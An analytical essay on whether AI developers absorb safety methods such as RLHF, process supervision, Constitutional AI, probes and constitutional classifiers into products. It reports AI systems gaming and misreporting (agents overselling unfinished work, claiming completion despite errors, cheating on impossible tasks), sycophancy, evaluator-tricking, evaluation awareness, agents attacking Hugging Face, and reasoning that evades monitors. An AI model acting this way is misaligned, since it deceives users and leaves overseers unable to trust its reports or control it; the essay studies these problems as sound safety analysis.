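By then RLHF seemed ready for production, and some of Christiano's team began applying it there. OpenAI deployed an early version of InstructGPT in January 2021 and made InstructGPT the default for its API customers a year later. OpenAI wrote that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. It said it had worked to reduce InstructGPT's benchmark losses because developers are less likely to adopt an alignment method that makes models worse at tasks people care about.

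The first deployment came about three and a half years after the 2017 paper, but only about sixteen months after the GPT-2 experiments. Most of the delay came before anyone had shown that the method worked on language models, so it is weak evidence of commercial reluctance. It is harder to judge whether sixteen months is fast, because the absorption claim is a comparison between useful methods and those that impose an alignment tax, and this is only one method.

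OpenAI also noted that it trained its deployed models slightly differently from those in the InstructGPT paper. One commenter on Christiano's post, citing OpenAI's index of its models, wrote that text-davinci-002 seemed to have learned by imitating the answers that human reviewers rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained using reinforcement learning with a reward model and came out a few days before ChatGPT. So for much of 2022, OpenAI's customers may have been using models trained on human feedback but without reinforcement learning.

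The arrangement was useful to the researchers too. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* described the company's paying customers as a source of feedback on how well alignment techniques worked in the real world.

ChatGPT brought RLHF to a much larger public in November 2022. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites an estimate of 100 million users within two months, and reports that a $10 billion deal with Microsoft was bringing the technology into Office and Bing. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines the public documents for six series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It describes RLHF, or a similar technique, as the standard way to align a language model after pretraining.

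Some developers have modified RLHF by replacing much of the human feedback with feedback from AI, while others train directly on the comparisons. According to Lambert, by 2024 people in the field largely saw RLHF as one post-training tool among several, and one that a developer might not need. Developers still used human preferences in 2026, but the industry was paying more attention to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

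### Credit and ownership

OpenAI's papers and announcements show how the named owners changed:

| Date | Work | Team or people named | How OpenAI presented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Atari games and simulated robots | OpenAI's safety team, with DeepMind's | A step towards safe AI |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Eight authors, including Irving and Christiano | Bringing safety techniques closer to conversation |
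| 2020 | Summaries | Reflection team, led by Christiano | Safety work and a test of usefulness |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Alignment team, led by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike | The first use of alignment research in its product |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | "OpenAI" as author, with John Schulman first in the acknowledgements | A model that interacts in conversation |

RLHF still carried the "alignment" label when it entered the product in January 2022. Lowe's team had split off to put the method into production but still published under the Alignment name. To the extent that the label changed, it changed with ChatGPT.

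Christiano, who had left OpenAI at the start of 2021, says only that he thinks Schulman's team built ChatGPT. The acknowledgements in OpenAI's launch post are consistent with this. But they are poor evidence that RLHF passed from safety researchers to people unconnected with them, because Schulman and Jacob Hilton, both among the first names listed, had co-authored the InstructGPT paper.

Schulman is also hard to classify. Christiano argued that Schulman wanted to make useful things and would have used RLHF, or something equally good, without any push from safety researchers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Schulman was motivated by safety. In August 2024 Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. If one person can both lead a product team and care about alignment, a change of team name doesn't show who deserves the credit.

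Writers outside OpenAI label this work differently. In January 2022, Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* presented InstructGPT as alignment research. Chalkidis still called this stage of training "alignment" in 2025. His choice of companies favours that label, however, because he excluded the French developer Mistral for saying so little about alignment in its documents. Lambert credits the 2017 paper but mostly talks about "post-training". He explains RLHF as a way to train for goals that are easy to judge but hard to write down, which was the paper's practical motive.

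No one appears to have systematically counted whom papers, company announcements and news reports credit for RLHF. The claim that safety researchers lost the credit therefore rests on anecdotes, some of which support it and some of which contradict it.

The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team is a poor example of absorption, though it is sometimes cited as one. OpenAI set the team up in July 2023 under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both men resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. The team mainly studied a future problem that few customers were paying to solve, so this looks more like a company closing a team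 that did expensive research than one adopting a profitable safety method.

### Would supervised training have done as well?

Christiano published his defence of RLHF in January 2023, while ChatGPT was spreading. He wrote that the method was not yet very important to companies' profits, because imitation learning (training a model to copy good examples) worked nearly as well. Habryka found this baffling, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of extra investment.

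Christiano and others pointed out that GPT-3 was a poor comparison because ChatGPT came from a stronger base model, GPT-3.5. Christiano preferred to compare text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, and he considered the difference modest. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could easily talk to it and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

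Users disagreed about this too. One who had worked with OpenAI's models on most days for about a year found the step from the base model to text-davinci-002 much larger than the step from there to text-davinci-003. Another had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and been unimpressed, but found ChatGPT qualitatively better on the day of its release. The 002 and 003 models may have differed in other ways besides the use of reinforcement learning, so even a careful comparison might not have isolated its effect.

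The summarization experiment offers some support for Habryka, since training with feedback beat supervised training by a wide margin. But testing Christiano's argument requires comparing feedback with a similar budget spent on high-quality demonstrations, and OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't done this because of the cost.

The writer Gwern Branwen then guessed that Microsoft had trained its erratic Bing chatbot without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced an "economically unviable" product. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just done the supervised training badly. Bing repeated itself a lot, but text-davinci-002 did not, even though it was trained without full RLHF. Bing also searched the web, which gave users a way to manipulate it that they didn't have with ChatGPT.

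Another commenter suggested that both sides might be partly right, because RLHF might add little to a model's good answers but do more to prevent bad ones. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot could care a lot about that difference, even if it barely affected average scores. Bing is weak evidence, though, because the argument depends on a guess about how it was trained. Microsoft also kept the service running after limiting the length of conversations.

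Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. But Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived only one to four weeks later if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the $10 billion would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does.

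These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks by his figures. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Christiano always expected companies to adopt RLHF eventually, which matters more for the absorption claim. He thought the most likely alternative was a world in which cruder methods worked just as well. Habryka pointed out that apart from OpenAI, only Anthropic had set up its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT, and that many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. This weakens the case that companies quickly find and adopt any safety method with a negative tax. Until ChatGPT made the commercial benefit obvious, RLHF spread mainly when people who already knew how to use it moved to other companies.

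### Who steers the method afterwards

RLHF trains a model to do whatever its raters reward, even when the raters are mistaken. In 2017, OpenAI warned that its agents could learn to trick their evaluators. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers had asked labellers to check that summaries were accurate. The labellers came to favour sentences copied straight from the original, so the model learned to copy.

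The researchers could improve the human feedback because they controlled the experiments. They added visual cues to help people judge the robot's depth, and for the later summarization project they trained their labellers more carefully and kept in close contact with them. Many more people judge a product, and they do so without instructions.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

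The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users can also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. With the main signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If users' ratings make up 40% of the total reward, the scores become

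$$\text{frank: } 0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 5 = 6.8$$

$$\text{flattering: } 0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 9 = 7.2$$

and training favours flattery, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either answer.

OpenAI's tests missed the new model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like sycophantic answers.

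OpenAI said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some volunteers try updates early. These changes address the failure fairly directly, but they leave the company to decide how much flattery is too much. Chalkidis found this to be common, since developers' documents often leave unclear who chose a model's objectives and rarely explain which objective should take priority when two conflict.

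One could also read the episode as a market success, since users complained and OpenAI reversed the update within days. Complaints can correct a model this way when the fault is obvious, but users who enjoy a slightly flattering model would rarely complain and would often rate it well.

In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was moving its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who shaped its models' personalities and worked on reducing sycophancy, into the larger Post Training team. The researchers were already working on OpenAI's products, so this isn't a clear case of safety work becoming product work. Being closer to the people who train the models could give them more influence over which behaviours are rewarded in training, but it could also make it harder for them to object when the ratings are good.

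## What became of other safety methods, cheap and costly

RLHF is only one method, and a company might have wanted it for reasons that don't apply to other methods. Five other methods also began with a safety motive, and their costs differed widely. These five aren't a random sample, because people write about the methods they have heard of.

### Process supervision

Process supervision is a good test of the absorption claim because its developers announced a negative alignment tax early and hoped it would lead to adoption. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (May 2023) reported better results in mathematics from judging each step of a solution than from judging only the final answer. It called this a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". The safety worry was that a model rewarded only for right answers can learn to reach them by reasoning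 that nobody would approve of.

The evidence came from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained the GPT-4 base model to write solutions one step per line, and labellers marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used them to train a reward model that estimates the probability $p$ that each step is correct, and scored a solution of $n$ steps by multiplying the estimates:

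$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

A solution with ten steps at 98% each scores 0.82. If one step falls to 30%, the score falls to 0.25, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

A second reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. The model trained on steps selected a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and the model trained on final answers did so 72.4% of the time. The most common answer was correct 69.6% of the time. On 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 solutions each, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

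The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran smaller experiments using the same solutions for both methods. The large step-trained model replaced the human labellers. Process supervision performed better with every amount of data tested. The gap narrowed when the large model also supplied the labels for final answers, because it gave low scores to solutions that had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

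Some readers of the announcement were unconvinced. One asked what alignment means when a model is solving mathematics problems. Another noted that the results were about capability and related to safety only by analogy.

The experiment's design strengthens this objection. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions was never rewarded for its reasoning. They compared reward models only by how well they picked among finished solutions, and found that process supervision improved the picking. But the main safety benefit OpenAI described in its announcement was that process supervision trains a model to reason in ways people endorse, and the researchers did not train such a model in this experiment.

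Process supervision also had a development tax, because a person had to provide every step label, while a computer could check the final answers to most of these problems automatically. Lightman and colleagues expected this difference to matter less in fields where answers are harder to check.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried step rewards in large-scale reinforcement learning and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model of that name, lists three problems. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since AI judges may be unreliable and human judging doesn't scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, which developers then have to retrain. The benefit was small compared with the extra computation, though DeepSeek cautioned that its failure didn't mean the approach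 couldn't work.

DeepSeek instead rewarded its first version, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for using the required format. It sampled 16 answers to each question and compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

$A_i$ sets how strongly training pushes the model towards answer $i$. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Then $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training reinforces every step of a correct answer equally, including any bad step that happened to do no harm. OpenAI had warned about this in 2023, but R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

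*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that step rewards are unnecessary where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and that rewarding only outcomes may not be enough for tasks like creative writing. If so, process supervision lost its advantage in mathematics, where OpenAI had measured it. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because Lightman and colleagues had tested step-trained reward models only on ranking finished answers, and DeepSeek also found them good at that. The alignment tax was negative for ranking answers but positive when DeepSeek used the method to train a model.

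OpenAI has not said whether its reasoning models, starting with o1 in September 2024, learned from step rewards, but its recent advice discourages them. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. One of them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The aim is to stop models from learning to evade the people and systems that monitor that reasoning. Readable reasoning can help overseers notice harmful intentions that a model's answers alone might not reveal, though *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this opportunity may be fragile.

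OpenAI hadn't always followed this rule itself. It disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought (CoT) in some of the training of its recent models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

The safety advice has nearly reversed in three years. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to reward reasoning that people approve of, and by 2026 it wanted to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. A company that quickly adopted process supervision because of its negative alignment tax might now be removing it for safety reasons.

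Keeping reasoning readable also has a small tax. DeepSeek added a reward for reasoning in one language because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes a different "monitorability tax", the extra computation needed to run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can match the larger one and is easier to monitor.

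### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaces people's judgements about harm with those of an AI model that follows written principles. Anthropic published the method in December 2022, partly to reduce the evasive replies its earlier assistants had learned to give and partly to find out whether AI could help supervise other AI.

In the first stage, the model answered a harmful prompt, criticised its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked whichever fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a preference model on those choices, as RLHF does with human choices. People still supplied the ratings for helpfulness.

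Crowdworkers found the assistant trained with Constitutional AI less harmful than Anthropic's earlier ones at a similar level of helpfulness. The method also saved labour, because changing what an RLHF model avoids may require new human labels, whereas a developer using Constitutional AI can edit the principles and run the process again. Constitutional AI therefore has a negative development tax compared with RLHF for harmlessness. It may still have a positive one compared with no harmlessness training, since generating and judging the answers takes computing power.

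The labour-saving part has been adopted most widely. To make R1 helpful, DeepSeek had an earlier model, V3, compare pairs of answers to ordinary questions. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that position wouldn't bias the result. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, which took at least 264,000 judgements, and few companies would want to pay people to make that many.

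Anthropic had used AI feedback for harmlessness and human feedback for helpfulness. DeepSeek used AI feedback for helpfulness and called the result a "helpful reward model" in its report. For harmlessness, it trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. This looks a lot like absorption, because a technique for supervising AI safely has become a cheap way to make a chatbot more pleasant, under a neutral name. But DeepSeek might have done this even if Anthropic had never published anything, since asking a strong model to compare two answers is a fairly obvious way to save money.

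The written principles, however, still have their original name. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes Anthropic's constitution as the top-level guide for how it trains Claude. Anthropic publishes the document and draws attention to it, so the company has apparently seen no commercial reason to change the name.

The same article describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being to a model's regular post-training. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, sycophancy, health and other areas, and it followed helpful instructions as readily as before. Although this training runs in the same pipeline as product training, OpenAI published the result on its alignment page. However, the benchmarks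 mostly measure good behaviour, so they are a poor guide to the alignment tax.

### Self-other overlap

AE Studio had offered self-other overlap as an example of a design that might have a negative alignment tax. Carauleanu, Vaiana, Rosenblatt and colleagues tested the method in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). Drawing on research on empathy in people, they thought a model might deceive others less if it represented them much as it represented itself.

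They wrote pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they were about the model or about someone else. Training then reduced the difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts. In simplified form, it minimised

$$\lVert h_{\text{self}} - h_{\text{other}} \rVert^2$$

where each $h$ is the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces for a prompt.

In the main test, the model has a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another. A burglar will go to whichever room the model names, and the prompt gives the model the goal of keeping the expensive object. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it sent the burglar to the cheap object. For a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2%, with no observed loss of general performance. For models with 27 billion and 78 billion parameters, they fell from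 100% to 9.3% and 2.7% respectively, with a small loss of general performance.

These effects are large, but the scenario is odd. A model that tells a burglar where the valuables are is being honest but failing at the goal in its prompt. The training may have made the model more honest, or worse at keeping its own interests separate from the burglar's. The difference would matter to a business that uses an agent to negotiate with suppliers.

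The measured tax ranges from about zero to slightly positive, which falls short of what AE Studio was looking for. No large developer appears to have announced that it uses the method. This is consistent with the absorption claim, under which companies have no reason to hurry to adopt a method like this. But it could also be because the paper is recent, came from a small outside company, and has thin evidence.

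### Interpretability

The commercial use of interpretability that is easiest to find is in monitoring, and it relies on one of the field's simplest tools. A linear probe estimates the probability that a text is harmful from the model's internal activity as it processes that text:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is again a list of numbers from inside the model, and developers fit $w$ and $b$ to examples of harmful and harmless text. The model already calculates $h$, so the probe adds very little computation. If $h$ contains 8,000 numbers, the probe takes about 8,000 multiplications, while a model with 70 billion parameters takes roughly 70 billion for each word or piece of a word.

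Researchers at Anthropic found that linear probes detected harmful exchanges about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with virtually no extra computation. They wanted more tests against attackers who adapt to the probe. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed systems in which a probe makes the first check by early 2026. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists work on training and deploying "activation classifiers", which also read a model's internal activity, to interrupt behaviour that breaks the company's policies.

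Products use interpretability, at least in the modest form of probes, and the companies still call it safety. The probes are far from the field's main ambition, because a probe can flag a question about explosives without anybody understanding how the model would have answered it.

More ambitious interpretability tools can help developers audit models before release. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text, and found cases in which Claude seemed to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. This helps a company understand its model, but customers would hardly notice it. Some researchers doubt that interpretability has yet made any major difference to what models can do, and if they are right, it has given developers little to build into their products.

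Anthropic and Google DeepMind fund their own interpretability teams, and investors have begun to fund the work elsewhere. Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, announced in April 2025 that it had raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with Goodfire and three other outside groups to assess its models from inside the company. Goodfire's role is mainly to monitor and debug training runs. A tool for finding out why one training run is producing a deceptive model might also show why another is producing a model that programs badly, so debugging seems the most likely way for interpretability to become ordinary product work.

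### Constitutional classifiers

Constitutional classifiers are models that screen what users ask and what the main model replies. Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, introduced them in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote rules about allowed and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's successor paper, gives the main motive as keeping people from extracting dangerous information, particularly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hardly any customers want that information, so all customers share the cost of a filter that does nothing for most of them.

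The first version needed 23.7% more computing power to run, more than twice the 10% tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive. It also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For a service with ten million conversations a day, that would be 38,000 more refusals a day.

Anthropic nevertheless deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about four months after the paper. RLHF had taken about sixteen months to reach OpenAI's customers after the GPT-2 experiments, even though it improved the product. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic had designed the classifiers for deployment and by then had far more practice releasing models. Still, an alignment tax well above Leike's threshold didn't slow the adoption of this method.

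The cost came down afterwards. Much of the saving comes from checking in two stages, with a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on exchanges that look suspicious. If the cheap check adds $c_1$ to the computing bill, the expensive one would add $c_2$ when applied to everything, and a share $q$ of exchanges goes on to it, the total is

$$c_1 + q\,c_2$$

Suppose a light check adds 0.1% to the compute for every exchange, and a heavy check adds 25% but runs only on the 4% of exchanges that look suspicious. The total overhead is then 1.1%, compared with 25% for running the heavy check on everything. Linear probes suit the first stage well because they need so little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a system that uses one-fortieth of the compute of a single heavy classifier the researchers built for comparison, and that refuses 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate,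 ten million conversations would produce 5,000 refusals.

Anthropic adopted the method while it was expensive, so testing the absorption claim against only the present state of the industry could mislead. Someone who looked only at the 2026 system would find a cheap method in use and might conclude that companies adopt cheap methods.

Monitoring can still require substantial computing power in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of its own models during training, evaluation and other work involving tools. Activation classifiers check every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step, and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power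 used by the activity it covers. The classifiers may need almost no extra computing power, but a person or another model has to investigate what they flag.

Refusals can also rise much more than they did at Anthropic. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 safety questions with and without an outside filter that it calls a risk control system. The filter reduced unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% and raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. Many of those refusals may have been reasonable, because the test was full of sensitive questions, but DeepSeek rated a refusal below a safe and informative answer. In the same test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of the questions and refused only 3.6%.

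DeepSeek also lets anyone download R1 and run it on their own computers, but the download doesn't include the filter. DeepSeek advises developers who do this to add a similar one. They can save the cost of a filter by ignoring the advice, an option Anthropic's customers don't have.

### How the cases bear on the absorption claim

Of these cases, AI feedback best supports the claim that companies quickly adopt methods with a negative alignment tax. It saved money and spread, and its name in DeepSeek's report has no connection with safety. Process supervision counts against the claim, unless its tax was never negative where it mattered. That defence is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any useful method that companies reject could turn out to have had a hidden drawback.

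Constitutional classifiers are evidence against the idea that a positive alignment tax keeps a method out of products, but they fit the narrower prediction that methods with a positive tax are still called safety methods after adoption. However, some low-tax methods are still called that too, such as linear probes and Anthropic's constitution, so a method's tax doesn't determine whether people call it a safety method.

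| Method | Safety motive | Measured cost or gain | Adoption | Name in use | Absorption claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process supervision | Reward reasoning that people endorse | 78.2% against 72.4% when ranking answers; not worth the computation in DeepSeek's training | Dropped by DeepSeek; OpenAI has not said | Process supervision, or process reward models | Counts against quick adoption |
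| Constitutional AI: AI feedback | Supervise AI with AI | Fewer human labels | Anthropic; similar feedback at DeepSeek | Often just a reward model | Fits |
| Constitutional AI: written principles | Make the rules for a model explicit | No separate figure | Anthropic | Constitution | Counts against loss of the label |
| Self-other overlap | Reduce deception | Deceptive answers down from 73.6–100% to 2.7–17.2%; little or no loss of performance | No known use by a large developer | Safety research | Fits weakly |
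| Interpretability: linear probes | Detect harmful use and behaviour | Almost no extra computation | Anthropic, Google DeepMind; related classifiers at OpenAI | Safety or monitoring | Fits on adoption, not on the label |
| Constitutional classifiers | Block dangerous information | First version: 23.7% more computation, 0.38 points more refusals | Anthropic, within about four months | Safeguards | Counts against slow adoption; fits on the label |

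## Does profit or ease of measurement decide what is adopted?

AI feedback and linear probes cost little and spread quickly, but their fast adoption could reflect profit, ease of measurement or both. The two are hard to separate because methods that improve a product are also easy to test. If a company trains a chatbot to follow instructions more closely, it can soon tell from users' ratings and return visits whether the training worked. A method that removed hidden goals from a model would bring in no obvious revenue, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether it had worked.

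In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was informative and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, they mostly have to rely on thinking about it, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way. Capabilities research includes a lot of number-go-up work, while much alignment research is normal science and some is conceptual. A company that followed its clearest metrics would therefore favour capabilities research, even if nobody there was thinking about profit.

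### Separating the two explanations

The table sorts four safety goals by whether customers pay for them and how easily a developer can check them.

| | Easier to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay for it | Following instructions: OpenAI's default for API customers from January 2022, now standard | Honest reporting on long tasks: faults persisted in leading models in 2026 |
| Little visible profit | Refusing help with weapons: Anthropic adopted a costly filter within about four months, but DeepSeek's downloadable R1 came without one | Absence of hidden goals: companies study the problem but can't confirm success |

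Dishonest reports and weapons are the two test cases that can separate the explanations. If profit decides what is adopted, companies would have fixed dishonest reports and neglected weapons, whereas they would have done the reverse if ease of measurement decides. The other two goals can't separate the explanations, because both predict that companies will adopt instruction following and neglect hidden goals.

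Anthropic's filter suggests that ease of measurement matters more than profit, because the company adopted it despite the cost, and a developer can test such a filter by sending harmful requests and counting the answers. Separate tests of this kind agree fairly well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks with a test of whether jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, work on models. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, the correlation across 19 models was 0.72, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97.

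DeepSeek is a counterexample, because it tested its own filter and still left it out of the download. Anthropic may have had commercial reasons to block weapons information, such as avoiding a scandal or strict regulation. "Little visible profit" means only that customers aren't paying for the filter directly.

Even instruction following is harder to measure than it seems. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested 14 models on a shopping task that all of them could do almost equally well, but their scores for identifying what the user wanted done differed almost threefold. A benchmark with clearly stated tasks would not reveal this difference, though a customer with a vague request would notice it.

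### Models that oversell their work

Much of the evidence on whether AI agents report their work honestly comes from people who give them long tasks. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that when he worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't.

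In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one operation while it carries on with others. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

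Another agent ran a script to set up some new machines, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and reported that the task was done. A third merged several solutions to a problem without clearly warning Greenblatt that one of them got its high score by cheating. It knew about the cheating and said so as soon as he asked. He also tried to stop agents from quitting early by requiring them to state that they had completed a checklist, but they sometimes said so without having completed it.

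He thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. Suppose an agent has done half of a task. An honest report earns a reward of 0.5, while a claim to have finished earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches the omission. If the grader catches a share $d$ of false claims, the expected reward for overselling is

$$(1-d)\times 1 + d \times 0 = 1-d$$

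Overselling is the better strategy whenever the grader misses more than half of the omissions. If the grader catches 30% of them, overselling scores 0.7 on average. These invented numbers illustrate how training could teach a model to oversell without anyone wanting it to.

Greenblatt calls the result "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, and doesn't think it reflects a coherent plan or deliberate sabotage. In many of his examples, he found it hard to tell how much of the problem was misalignment and how much was the model not being good enough at the task.

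The persistence of the problem seems to count against the profit explanation, since customers presumably dislike paying for unfinished work. But a customer who can't tell that a report is false has no reason to switch to another company, so poor measurement also weakens the profit motive. Greenblatt also used the models in an unusual way, often leaving agents to work alone on very difficult tasks. He expects these problems to be less common when a programmer closely supervises ordinary software work. The customers who bring in most of the revenue may have encountered the problem much less often.

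Greenblatt had expected Anthropic's models to be well aligned because of the company's reports. He suspects that Anthropic had fitted its models too closely to its measurements and its staff's experience, and that commercial incentives may have led it to understate problems. Anthropic described a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the best-aligned so far on nearly everything it could measure. Greenblatt, who had only public documents to go on, guessed that the improvement on tasks like his would be modest.

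One of those measurements fits neither explanation very well. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview impossible tasks and clearly told it not to cheat, it still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic was explicitly trying to reduce this. Customers would like an agent that doesn't cheat, and Anthropic had a test for cheating, so the problem may persist because it is difficult to fix.

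### Replies to Greenblatt

Wei Dai had argued that leaders hold back deployment only for problems they understand. Dai thought Greenblatt's examples might not be the most serious problem. People can see overselling even on fairly easy tasks, so developers may fix it. They could then have models that seem aligned and try hard but still make innocent mistakes on the hardest alignment problems. Those mistakes would be harder to notice, because the solutions would look good to both people and the models themselves.

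A LessWrong commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* agreed that current AI systems are very unlikely to be scheming, that is, behaving well now in order to gain power later. This is compatible with Greenblatt's account, since a model can mislead its users without a long-term plan.

A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* also blamed reinforcement learning, and thought it affected even Claude. The commenter wanted outsiders to confirm that Anthropic wasn't training its models against its own alignment tests. If it were, good results would be weaker evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

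*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a comparatively optimistic piece about alignment written after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, says models still frequently exploit loopholes in their tasks. In its view, this doesn't look like scheming for power, but optimists have to explain why it persists.

### Hidden goals

Hidden goals are harder to check than overselling because a model that conceals its goals successfully will pass the same tests as one with no hidden goals. Greenblatt imagines two possible futures that look alike until a scheming system acts. In "Lurkville", AI systems are scheming but nobody has caught them, and in "Easyland", they aren't scheming at all.

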